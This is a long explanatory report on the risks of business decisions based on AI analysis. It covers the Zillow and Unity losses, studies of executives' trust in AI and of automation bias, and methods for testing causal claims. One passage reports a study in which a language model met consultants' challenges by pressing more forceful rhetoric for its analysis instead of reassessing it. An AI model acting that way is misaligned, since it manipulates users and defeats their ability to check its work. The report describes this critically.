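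The winner's curse may have added to the losses, although Zillow's announcement doesn't mention it. Suppose a company's offers are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5%. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that value, the company will overpay by about 4% on the homes it buys. In practice, some owners accept less for a quick sale, which reduces the overpayment.

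Management decided how much to stake on the forecasts. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought. With the same average error on 1,000 homes, Zillow would have lost about $31 million, a tenth as much. Barton's remark also implies that the errors ranged more widely than management had planned for. Zillow's announcement gives no history of forecast errors, so outsiders can't judge whether the planned range was reasonable when the company expanded.

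Zillow also lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes as fast as it had planned, a problem that a better price model would not have fixed. The delays pushed sales into the next quarter and exposed the company to price changes for longer. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* notes that Zillow had already paused buying in October, citing a backlog of renovations and closings.

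Closing the business was a separate judgement about risk and return. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes Zillow's reasoning that Zillow Offers could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would need too much capital and make earnings too volatile. Zillow might have made the same decision with a somewhat better model. The case also differs from the churn example because a company buying homes needs to forecast their prices. Zillow's model predicted the right quantity, but not accurately enough for the risks management took in relying on it.

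### Unity's advertising model

Unity, which makes software for building video games, also sells advertising inside them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to decide how much to bid for each available advertising space, according to Briefing.com's *Story Stocks*. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks*, chief executive John Riccitiello told investors that a fault in the company's platform had made the tool less accurate. Bad data from a large customer had also made some of Unity's training data worthless.

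Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022, with roughly 60% falling in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. These shares total 100%, so the estimate appears to exclude revenue Unity had already lost in February and March. Riccitiello called the problem "self-inflicted" and described the rest of the market as healthy. Executives have an interest in presenting a problem as temporary, but he could have given a more flattering explanation than a fault in the company's own systems.

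The $110 million includes the effect of inaccurate predictions and the time Unity needed to rebuild its data, retrain the model and win back spending from customers. It also includes the effect of delaying new advertising products because staff were busy with repairs. Unity didn't publish a figure for each part, so nobody outside the company can calculate what the faulty model alone cost.

Management's choices before the fault contributed to the damage. Riccitiello admitted that Unity had "built more for growth and less for resiliency", and the company was installing monitoring, alerts and recovery systems to deal with future data problems quickly. Unity had also become more dependent on Pinpointer, whose use grew significantly after Apple restricted the tracking of iPhone users. A check on incoming data might have stopped the bad records before they reached the model, but no change to the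 model's design would have protected it from corrupted training data that nobody caught. Unity reported that total revenue grew 9% year on year in the second quarter, down from 36% in the first.

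## How executives respond to AI advice

Zillow and Unity lost money partly because so much of their business depended on a model's predictions. Most leaders face a smaller version of this problem whenever they must decide how much weight to give an AI analyst's finding. Few experiments have studied how executives make this decision. One asked them to forecast a share price.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

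*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports the procedure and the figures. Each participant looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip maker, whose shares had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast with peers in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

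| | Discussed with peers | Consulted ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the forecast | −$2.20 | +$5.11 |
| Forecasts with decimals | Less common than before | More common than before |
| Accuracy after one month | Better than the first forecast | Worse than the first forecast |

Çelebi doesn't give the size of the changes in accuracy. Accuracy is also the weakest of the three results, because the researchers compared every forecast with the same price. If both groups started with the same average forecast, F, the peer group ended at F − 2.20 and the ChatGPT group at F + 5.11. The midpoint is about F + 1.46, so the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer if Nvidia's price had ended the month above that. A proper test of accuracy needs many shares and many months, so recruiting 3,000 executives instead of 300 wouldn't have solved this problem.

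The change in the forecasts is better evidence, since participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or talk with peers. But no group did both, and no group reconsidered its forecasts alone. Some of the $7.31 gap therefore comes from peers making each other more cautious. The result is relevant to a leader choosing between a chatbot and a colleague, but it can't show what happens when a team uses ChatGPT in its usual meeting.

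The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence. This is a rough measure, because someone who copies a price from ChatGPT to the nearest cent may feel no surer of it. A better measure would be how often the actual price fell within a range the person gave, which again requires more than one price.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the optimism, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends and the impression its detailed answers made on executives. The experiment didn't separate these explanations, but other research supports the one about trends. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models expect recent trends in share returns to continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. Rewording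 the prompt reduced the reliance on trends only modestly, according to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green.

The ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment had no current market data, so an assistant that can search the news might give different advice. The error may also be smaller for a typical business metric. In simulations, Chen, Green and colleagues found that models over-extrapolated most when a series had little persistence from one period to the next. A retailer's revenue is usually more persistent than a stock's return.

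### What executives say about trusting AI

Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers in August 2026. All of them used AI at work, and all worked at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports how many said they trusted AI more than their own judgement:

| Group | People surveyed | Trust AI over their own judgement |
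|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) | 2,952 | 16.3% |

If the sample is close to random, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for executives and 2 for managers. These margins are too wide to tell whether executives or managers trust AI more, but both groups clearly differ from individual contributors. Charter counted vice presidents, owners and founders as executives, so the first row covers more than chief executives and their immediate colleagues.

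Peck points out that these figures measure stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice when they make important decisions. And an executive who barely knows a subject may be right to trust the AI's answer over her own guess.

Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports on a survey in which 81% of executives said they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. But executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. He also says that AI is good at summaries, which are much of what a leader needs, while workers deal with the details where its errors become visible. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

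Companies that sell software or advice have sponsored similar surveys. The business software company SAP paid for a survey of 300 senior executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025) reports that 44% would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned, and 74% had more confidence in advice from AI than from family and friends. Batchelder gives the second comparison as "colleagues or friends", which would be a much stronger finding, since colleagues know the business. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026) describes a survey by the technology company Confluent in which 46% of British executives said they relied on AI more than on colleagues' advice.

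Other vendors have found much less confidence. WisdomAI (2026), which sells AI analytics, surveyed more than 200 leaders of data, analytics and AI at large North American organisations. Only 19% were very confident in AI-generated answers, although 93% were using AI in analytics or experimenting with it. The consulting firm KUNGFU.AI commissioned a survey of 300 American executives. *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy* (KUNGFU.AI, 2026) reports that 74% had expressed more confidence in their company's AI strategy than they felt. The question was about strategy rather than any particular AI output, but the result is a reason to be careful with what executives say about AI in general.

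The high and low figures may be compatible, because someone can trust AI more than her own judgement without being very confident in either. WisdomAI also surveyed people who run data systems, who probably see more of those systems' faults than a chief executive does. Each sponsor also has an interest in its result. SAP used high trust in AI to promote its data product, and WisdomAI used low trust to argue that companies need AI that understands their business, which is what it sells.

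### Accepting an answer without checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking it against other evidence. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a 2026 preprint, reports three experiments on it in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this kind might be: "A lamp and a bulb cost 11 together, and the lamp costs 10 more than the bulb. How much is the bulb?" Many people immediately think of 1, but the answer is 0.50.

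Participants could consult an AI assistant and did so for more than half of the puzzles. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports about 31% accuracy with wrong advice, which implies about 46% without AI.

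If people always used the assistant as they did here, and p is the probability that it is right, the average change in accuracy would be

25p − 15(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. Even a mediocre assistant would therefore have raised the average score. But a business can't judge an assistant by its average score alone if one wrong answer could lead it to close a profitable product line.

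Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when they had just given a wrong answer. Executives therefore can't judge an AI's diagnosis by how sure they feel after reading it.

Elliott believes that pressure to answer quickly helps explain executives' trust in AI. In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Correct advice made up for some of the accuracy lost to hurrying, but wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the time limit. In the third experiment, wrong advice still lowered accuracy even though the researchers paid people for individual answers and gave them feedback. More time and a financial stake may help an executive, but these results give little reason to expect that they would be enough.

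Outside the laboratory, companies in a hurry can also skip the checks that would have caught an error. In KUNGFU.AI's survey, nearly four in five executives said their companies had shortened or overlooked testing when introducing AI.

Experienced professionals also accept wrong advice. In 2023, the consulting firm BCG ran an experiment with more than 750 of its own consultants. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, consultants who used GPT-4 for a business problem beyond the model's abilities did 23% worse than those who worked without it. Even those warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output. Newer models would probably solve that problem, so the 23% figure is out of date, but a better model doesn't fix people's failure to challenge its output.

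Challenging AI output doesn't always help. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 BCG consultants. When they questioned an AI-generated analysis, the model produced more forceful arguments for it instead of reassessing it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the consultants were using the model to recommend strategic decisions, and it sometimes gave them large amounts of data they hadn't requested.

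The study gives executives a reason not to treat "Are you sure?", typed into the same chat, as an independent check. It doesn't support the broader claim by Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, who told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model's defense of its recommendation wasn't necessarily misleading.

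### Explanations and stated confidence

Automated root-cause messages nearly always come with an explanation, and a reader might expect that to make errors easier to spot. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. The participants answered difficult factual questions after reading a response from an AI called Theta, which the researchers had invented so that they could control what it wrote. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI:

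| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones should have a large positive difference in the last column. The differences are small or negative partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

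Explanations made participants agree more with the AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. They also discouraged follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question when they saw only the answer, compared with 27.6% when they also saw an explanation. The explanation also raised their average confidence in the wrong answer from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

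Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open the links, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened more of them.

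Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The self-contradictory responses were under 180 words, and a contradiction between page 2 and page 11 of a revenue analysis would be much harder to notice.

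The evidence on stated confidence is less clear. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues describe recent studies in which researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of an AI's response or added phrases expressing doubt. Only some of these changes helped people decide when to rely on the AI, so a company needs to test its own wording on the people who will read it.

An accurate confidence label can also mislead if the reader applies it to the wrong claim. For example, a manager could easily take Mixpanel's "High" to mean that the stated cause is very likely to be correct.

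### Seeing causes in charts

Many root-cause messages include a chart, and people often read a chart of an association as evidence of a cause. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), participants wrote what they concluded from the same kind of correlated data shown in different formats. They drew a conclusion about correlation in 76% of trials with line graphs, 69% with scatterplots, 53% with bar charts and 50% with plain text. In other trials, some participants wrote that one thing "causes" or "leads to" another, and some assumed it without using such words. The researchers suggest that bar charts may remind people of controlled experiments.

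Bar charts and short sentences are also the usual formats for a root-cause finding. If the retailer's software shows one bar for conversion with the old checkout and a shorter one for the new, the chart looks the same as one from a randomised experiment. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) reviews several studies and concludes that people tend to see the variable that divides the data into groups, here the checkout, as a cause.

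People's existing beliefs also affect how they interpret data. In two online studies, *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) found that people had views about what causes what before they saw any data. These views combined with the association in the chart, so people saw too much causation in some cases and too little in others. The views also affected how confident people were. The retailer's chief executive, who already suspects the checkout, and the manager who built it could therefore look at the same two bars and disagree more than the data justify.

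None of these studies tested executives. Training in statistics might protect some leaders, but people can remember the difference between correlation and causation and still misread a chart. One participant in the 2019 study objected that a chart made no sense because there was "no correlation between the two", apparently meaning that neither caused the other.

### How caveats disappear before the decision

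A chief executive often reads a summary of an analysis, which someone else may have written from another summary. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that assumptions and doubts can disappear along the way even if everyone does their job competently. He calls this qualification attrition. At the hypothetical retailer, it might happen like this:

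| Document | What it states |
|---|---|
| AI analyst's report | Conversion fell by 0.4 points more in countries with the new checkout than elsewhere, or 0.2 without the day of the payment outage. Neither figure allows for demand that was already weakening in those countries. |
| Data team's summary | The new checkout appears to have reduced conversion by 0.2 to 0.4 points. |
| Chief executive's briefing | The new checkout reduced conversion by up to 0.4 points. |
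| Board slide | The new checkout cost us 0.4 points of conversion. |

The most serious change is in the second row, where a claim of association becomes a claim of effect. The later versions only make the effect sound more certain. By the time the board sees the slide, everyone in the room may be unaware that there was a question about demand.

Hill distinguishes this from ordinary shortening, since a one-page summary can keep an important assumption that a 60-page report buries. He also distinguishes it from the problem of opaque AI models, because a company can fully understand how its software works and still fail to pass the caveats on to its board. An executive using a model she can't inspect may be better informed than that board, provided she is told the model's tested accuracy and known limits.

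Hill's theoretical paper contains no new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The KUNGFU.AI survey suggests that the pressure managers feel to sound confident about AI could make it worse by giving them a reason to leave out doubts.

### When people reject good advice

People also ignore software that is more accurate than they are. Hill describes two sets of experiments that appear to disagree. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which is called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, which is called algorithm appreciation. The experiments had different conditions, so both results can be correct, and neither shows that executives generally defer to AI or resist it.

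In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, participants rejected 33% of the AI's correct answers when they saw only the answer, and 20% when it came with an explanation and sources. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don't* (2026) reports a survey by the software company WalkMe, which found that 54% of employees had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. The survey didn't measure whether the tools would have done the work well, so some of these employees may have been right to bypass them.

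Managers can miss correct answers by rejecting AI advice, even when AI improves their decisions overall. Suppose the retailer's managers, working alone, would find the true cause of a fall in revenue five times out of ten, and the software alone would find it seven times. Managers who consult the software find it six times. The software has helped them, but they would do better if they always accepted its answer. Hill cites a 2024 review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together do not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The results varied by task, so a company can't assume that adding a human reviewer or an AI assistant will improve every decision.

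Algorithmic advice can improve some business decisions, as it did in the field experiments where a system ranked customers by expected extra profit. The ranking addressed one narrow question, and the researchers could measure the result in money.

For broader decisions, the evidence is more about the quality of the advice than its results. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) tested AI advice on strategic, tactical and operational business scenarios containing ambiguous information. They conclude that AI can detect and resolve ambiguities that managers might overlook, but still needs human oversight. They scored the advice on qualities such as how well it justified its recommendation and whether a manager could act on it, so a high score doesn't show that a company following the advice would earn more.

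### What decides which error occurs

Whether an executive should follow every recommendation depends on how accurate the software is on the question at hand. Several conditions make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is good or bad.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies in which people often relied on AI appropriately for easy decisions but were much more overreliant on it for hard ones. A recommendation alone did little to help them understand a hard problem, so they had no basis for disagreeing with it. Overreliance also grew with repeated use over a longer period, even when each use was brief. Both conditions, difficulty and repeated use, apply to a chief executive who receives a root-cause message every Monday about markets she doesn't manage.

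In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong advice more often, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or were better at solving unfamiliar problems followed it less. It is unclear whether executives are more or less likely than others to follow wrong advice, because many probably enjoy difficult problems, but as a group they report more trust in AI than their staff do.

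Algorithm aversion depends on seeing the software make a mistake, and some mistakes are much easier to see than others. If the retailer's software forecasts revenue of 900,000 and the company takes 800,000, everyone can see the error by the end of the week. A false alarm that sends a team looking for a fault is nearly as visible. But if the software wrongly blames the new checkout and the chief executive restores the old one, sales will probably recover anyway, as they usually do after a bad week, making the mistake look like a success.

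If executives respond to visible errors as the people in the 2015 experiments did, they will tend to lose faith in forecasts and alerts, even useful ones, but keep trusting causal explanations. They would then be most likely to rely too much on the claims that their company's records can least support. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which followed executives using root-cause software over time.

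## Testing a causal explanation before acting on it

A company should test an explanation before acting on it, because a later recovery can make a wrong explanation look right. Some tests take minutes, while others take weeks and reduce sales, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

### Checking the data and the comparison

The easiest test is to check whether the change really happened. Suppose the hypothetical retailer's analytics software counts an order when the customer's phone loads the confirmation page. The new checkout loads that page slowly, and some customers close it after paying. The software then misses their orders, but only in countries with the new checkout. Every analysis of these records would attribute to the new checkout a loss that never occurred. Comparing the figures with the payment company's records would reveal the error.

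To catch false changes, someone should also check whether the definition of revenue has changed and whether the latest records are complete. Customers take weeks to return goods, so last week's revenue can look higher than it will be after returns, which may hide a real fall. If the change is real, these checks can't explain what caused it.

The next step is to check whether the groups compared were alike. Chou and colleagues at Netflix want each recorded factor to differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations between the groups. In the first email example, 80% of the emailed customers were loyal, compared with 20% of the others, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. The retailer could catch this difference with the check only if it had recorded loyalty.

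### Placebo outcomes, causes and dates

Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test on the job-training data by estimating the training's "effect" on earnings from before it began. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) examines what such tests can establish and groups them by whether the analyst changes the outcome, the supposed cause or the population.

The retailer can use desktop orders as a placebo outcome, because the new checkout runs only on phones and shouldn't affect them. Suppose the earlier estimate of −0.4 percentage points comes from mobile visits, and the same calculation for desktop visits gives −0.3. Then something other than the checkout reduced desktop conversion in those countries, and it probably reduced mobile conversion too.

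*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid placebo outcome. The action must not affect it, and the confounders that affect the real outcome must also affect it. Desktop conversion meets the second condition if demand weakened among both desktop and phone customers. It fails the first if people who give up on the mobile checkout finish their orders on a computer. Those extra orders could offset the weak demand and leave desktop conversion unchanged, so the test would miss the confounder.

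Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that opposing biases can hide confounding in this way, and they caution against treating the placebo result as a direct measure of the bias. Subtracting −0.3 from −0.4 would give the checkout's effect, −0.1, only if weak demand reduced conversion by the same amount on both devices.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) reports that software engineers completed more pull requests (proposed changes to code) when they used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot more heavily. But they may simply have used more AI of every kind in productive weeks. To test this, the researchers replaced the supposed cause, Copilot use, with the use of AI in programs such as Word and Excel, which should have little direct effect on finished code. The estimates were close to zero, the highest being about +3%, which makes general enthusiasm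 for AI a less likely explanation. However, this placebo test measured the number of days of use, while the main analysis measured depth of use, so the two results are not fully comparable.

An analyst can also change the date. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) examines a policy change at the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers repeated their analysis for 19 earlier dates on which the policy hadn't changed, and ranked the real result using

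p = (1 + number of placebo results at least as large) / 20.

Two measures of activity changed more at the real date than at any placebo date. The number of comments also fell more at the real date than at any placebo date, but at some placebo dates it rose by more than that fall, so the researchers are cautious about this result. They treat all these values as rankings, not significance tests, because the periods overlap.

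The retailer could repeat the estimate as if the new checkout had launched in each of 19 earlier weeks. If four of those 19 estimates are at least 0.4 points in either direction, then counting the real launch, p is 5/20, or 25%, and gaps of this size between the countries are fairly common. The test would still not detect the effect of a competitor's sale that began in the same week as the new checkout.

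Placebo tests are easy to pass when there is little data. If the desktop estimate is −0.3 points with a margin of error of 0.5, it isn't statistically significant, but the true desktop fall could be larger than the mobile one. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result.

A failed test can also mislead. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) responds to placebo tests that had reproduced an apparent link between scientists' use of language models and their output. The placebo groups contained 1.3 to 1.5 times as many real users as expected, so the tests may have picked up part of a real effect.

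Another version of the placebo test randomly shuffles the records of the supposed cause and estimates the effect again. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), a study of energy efficiency measures, does this 1,600 times. The average estimate should be about zero. This version can catch a calculation that finds effects where none exist, but despite its name, it provides no evidence against confounding. In the email example, shuffling would spread loyal customers evenly across both groups and give about zero, even though loyalty had badly distorted the original comparison. An AI analyst that reports "passed placebo test" should state which kind it ran.

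### Testing a causal graph

If an explanation comes with a causal graph, software can check the graph against the data. A missing arrow usually implies that two quantities are conditionally independent. Real data will contradict some of these implications even when the graph is largely right, because the statistical tests make errors and the graph may omit confounders. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, therefore compare the graph with random ones:

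1. List the independences that the graph implies, test each one and count the failures.
2. Shuffle the names of the variables without changing the graph's shape, and count the failures again. Repeat this many times.
3. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that have no more failures than the original.

If that share is above 5%, the original graph is not clearly better than random, and the test rejects it.

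The researchers tried this on three real datasets whose graphs they had good reason to trust. The data contradicted 8% of the implied independences for proteins in cells, 50% for the fuel consumption of cars and 22% for delays in a cloud application. A manager who expected almost no failures would have rejected all three graphs, but the comparison with shuffled graphs rejected none of them. On average, the comparison rejected graphs from simulated experts who knew the connections among at most 80% of the variables. It also rejected two of the three graphs that causal discovery software had drawn from the protein data.

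Eulig and colleagues call a graph that passes the test "corroborated (but not verified)", and they acknowledge that beating random graphs may seem a low bar. Some graphs can't fail the test because they imply no independences to check. The retailer's graph of weakening demand, the new checkout and orders is one of them. It connects every pair of variables, so no order records could contradict it.

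A second calculation detects this problem by finding the share of shuffled graphs that are equivalent to the original. For the retailer's graph, the share is 100%. For email ← loyalty → purchase, it is one third, which is still too high for a useful test. The method works better on large graphs, such as those linking dozens of business metrics. It took about five seconds for graphs with 10 variables and just under an hour for graphs with 200.

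### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No placebo test or graph test can rule out an unrecorded confounder. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst calculates how strong such a confounder would have to be to produce the whole result.

In the first email example, 26% of emailed customers bought something, compared with 14% of the others. The risk ratio is 26/14, or about 1.86. Suppose nobody recorded loyalty. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe the strength of a confounder with two ratios. For a confounder that divides customers into two kinds, they are:

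- a, how many times more common the keener kind of customer is in the emailed group than in the other group
- b, how many times more likely the keener customers are to buy than the rest

They prove that the confounder can inflate the risk ratio by no more than the bounding factor

B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1).

If a and b are equal, the confounder can explain the whole association only when both are at least

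RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.86 + √(1.86 × 0.86) ≈ 3.1,

where RR is the risk ratio. VanderWeele and Ding named this threshold the E-value in 2017, according to *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021). A confounder with both ratios below 3.1 is too weak to explain the whole association. If one ratio is below 3.1, the other must be above it.

Loyal customers make up 80% of the emailed group and 20% of the other group, so a is 4. They buy three times as often as occasional customers, so b is 3. The bounding factor is

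(4 × 3) / (4 + 3 − 1) = 2,

which is more than 1.86. Loyalty can therefore explain the whole association, and in this invented example it does. A manager who noticed only that 3 is less than 3.1 would wrongly dismiss it. By contrast, a confounder with two ratios of 2 has a bounding factor of only 1.33, and would leave a risk ratio of at least 1.4.

Whether an E-value of 3.1 is high depends on how strong the missing confounders could be. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming specific confounders that might be missing and comparing the E-value with the strength of known factors. A marketing team that picks its best customers can easily produce ratios of 3 or 4. The guidelines also recommend reporting an E-value for the confidence interval. With 1,000 customers in each group, the lower end of the interval for the risk ratio is about 1.54, which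 has an E-value of 2.5. A confounder that strong could make the result statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The E-value covers only confounding, so it doesn't account for errors in the records or biased selection of cases. Ding and VanderWeele need no assumptions to calculate how strong a confounder must be to explain away a result, but they acknowledge that choosing values for a particular confounder can itself be an assumption. An AI analyst can compute the E-value instantly, but someone still has to ask the marketing team how it chose the recipients.

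### Repeating the analysis

A company can also have many AI agents repeat the analysis independently to check whether the reported answer depends on unusual choices. Miao and colleagues call their procedure for this Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they added 20 agents with no stated belief to the 40 with opposing beliefs. The agents fitted about 6,000 models, and the final set contained the 4,392 that passed review. Producing the whole set cost about $100.

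The m-value measures how extreme a reported result is within such a set:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high).

A result with an m-value of 0.05 is among the most extreme 5% of the set of results produced by AI agents. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 results from human research teams, and 13.5% were below 0.05. This suggests selective reporting but doesn't prove it, because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. The m-value also depends on which agents and prompts produced the set. When the researchers rebuilt the set with a different AI model, the two sets agreed on 93% of the results that counted as extreme.

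The procedure also measures the uncertainty that a single analysis leaves out. The range containing the middle 95% of the agents' estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

The retailer's eight checkout estimates ranged from −0.4 to +0.3. The lowest and highest estimates each have an m-value of 2 × 1/8, or 0.25, which is the smallest possible with eight analyses. An m-value of 0.05 would require at least 40 analyses.

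Agreement among the analyses doesn't remove a bias they share. If weakening demand lowered all eight estimates by 0.5 points, the correct range would be +0.1 to +0.8, and the new checkout would have helped in every version. The m-values would be the same, because they depend only on the order of the results. An independent reviewer may also miss the problem. Miao and colleagues told their reviewers not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share. This rule is fair for judging analysts, but it covers unrecorded confounders.

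### Running an experiment

A randomised experiment costs more than the other tests, but it deals with confounders that nobody has thought of. Showing the old or new checkout to random visitors is the simplest design. The retailer should assign each customer to one version for the whole test, so that nobody sees both. Other decisions need other designs:

| Design | What chance assigns | Suitable for | Main weakness |
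|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Customers who receive no offers for several months | Emails, discounts and loyalty schemes | Lost sales in the holdout group |
| Regional test | Towns, regions or countries | Television advertising and delivery fees | Few regions to compare |
| Alternating periods | Days or weeks | Staffing, stock rules and other things customers share | Effects that carry over into the next period |

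A holdout group that receives no emails shows how much the whole email programme adds, which separate tests of each email can miss. It often costs less than managers fear. If the emails raise the purchase rate by one percentage point and each extra purchase earns 20, withholding them from 19,000 customers costs the retailer 3,800.

Regional tests prevent customers in one group from influencing the other, as long as the regions are far enough apart. But the number of regions matters more than the number of customers. There are 70 ways to divide the retailer's eight countries into two groups of four, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or about 3%. With six countries, the lowest possible p-value is 10%, so no result could be significant at the usual 5% level. eBay's experiments on search advertising avoided this problem by using 210 media markets.

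A company can test a change that affects everyone at once by turning it on and off in alternating periods, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Suppose a one-day discount raises orders from 1,000 to 1,100, but 60 of the extra orders come from people who would have bought the next day. The next day then has only 940 orders. Comparing the two days gives a gain of 160 orders, but the true gain is 40. Longer periods reduce this error but leave fewer periods to compare.

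Before a real test, a company can check its testing system with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same thing. If the system often reports a difference between the groups, it isn't reliable enough to compare two checkouts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares placebo tests to A/A tests.

### How many customers an experiment needs

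Suppose 14% of customers buy without an email, and the retailer wants to detect a change of one percentage point. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the email has no effect, and wants an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real change of that size. The number of customers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the purchase rates without and with the email. This gives about 19,500 for a rise to 15% and 18,300 for a fall to 13%, or about 19,000 either way. Detecting half a point takes roughly four times as many.

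A small experiment can mislead a chief executive whether or not it finds an effect. With only 1,000 customers in each group, the retailer would detect a true one-point rise about 10% of the time. A measured rise would have to exceed three points to be statistically significant, so any significant rise would be at least three times the true one.

She should also decide in advance when the test will end. If an AI analyst checks the data ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Statistical methods for repeated checks can correct for this, but only if the company chooses one beforehand.

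### Why advertising is hard to measure even with experiments

An experiment needs far more customers to measure profit than to measure whether they buy. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015) analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

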